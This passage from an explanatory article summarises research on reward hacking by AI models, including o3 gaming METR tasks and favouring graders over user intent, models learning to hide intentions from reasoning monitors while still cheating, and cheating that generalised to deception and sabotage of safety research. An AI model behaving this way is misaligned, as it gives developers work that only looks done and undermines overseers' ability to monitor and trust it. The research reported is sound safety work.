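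People who attempted METR's tasks had much the same information as o3 about what the designers wanted, and could earn more money by scoring higher. METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way, though it notes that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. The comparison still suggests that o3 and the people differed less in what they understood than in how they acted on it.

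### Measuring knowledge and priorities separately

It would be better to control what a model knows than to ask it afterwards. ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by giving a model programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass shows that the model followed the tests instead. Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more on it, with Claude models as the exception. If understanding intent were enough for acting well, one would expect more capable models to cheat less. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found that they did, so the overall trend is unclear.

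Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research went further in July 2026. According to Rogero, they trained o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and about what the grading software rewards. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its training went on. This is closer to a direct test of sufficiency than METR's question, because the researchers supplied the relevant facts on both sides. The result still covers only one model from 2025, in conflicts that the researchers designed.

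Not all gaming is of this kind. Rogero cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. Thaman suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Some of those models may have misunderstood what the user would accept, while others may have known the user would object and found an excuse. Similarly, when models used operations that a task had forbidden, METR could not tell whether they were exploiting a weak check or had forgotten the rule.

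Rogero's report comes from MIRI, which is a party to the dispute with Barnett and would benefit from evidence that understanding is not enough. But other organisations, including the companies that built the models, ran most of the experiments the report describes.

### Training a system to use what it knows

These results likely arise because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and a successful exploit scores well whether or not the model can predict that the user would object. METR's tasks probably resemble the tasks used to train models to get high scores more than those used to teach them to follow instructions. A model can then learn to act on its knowledge of intent in conversation and to ignore it when there is a score to maximise.

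An obvious remedy is to make that knowledge part of the reward, by having one model judge whether another has cheated and penalising any cheating it finds. This makes some use of the understanding that Barnett emphasised. It reduces cheating, but METR warns that it also rewards cheating that the judge can't detect. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning could learn to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then repairing the scoring program so that it no longer rewards those cheats.

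Anthropic has tried changing the instructions instead. In 2025 its researchers found that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. They then told models during training that cheating was acceptable. Those models still cheated in training, but the other bad behaviour mostly did not appear, perhaps because the models were no longer learning to act against what somebody wanted. Rogero calls the reason poorly understood and notes that later work has found gaps in the method. The method also changes what the user asks for, so the developer still has to repair the tests to get a model that writes the program she wanted.
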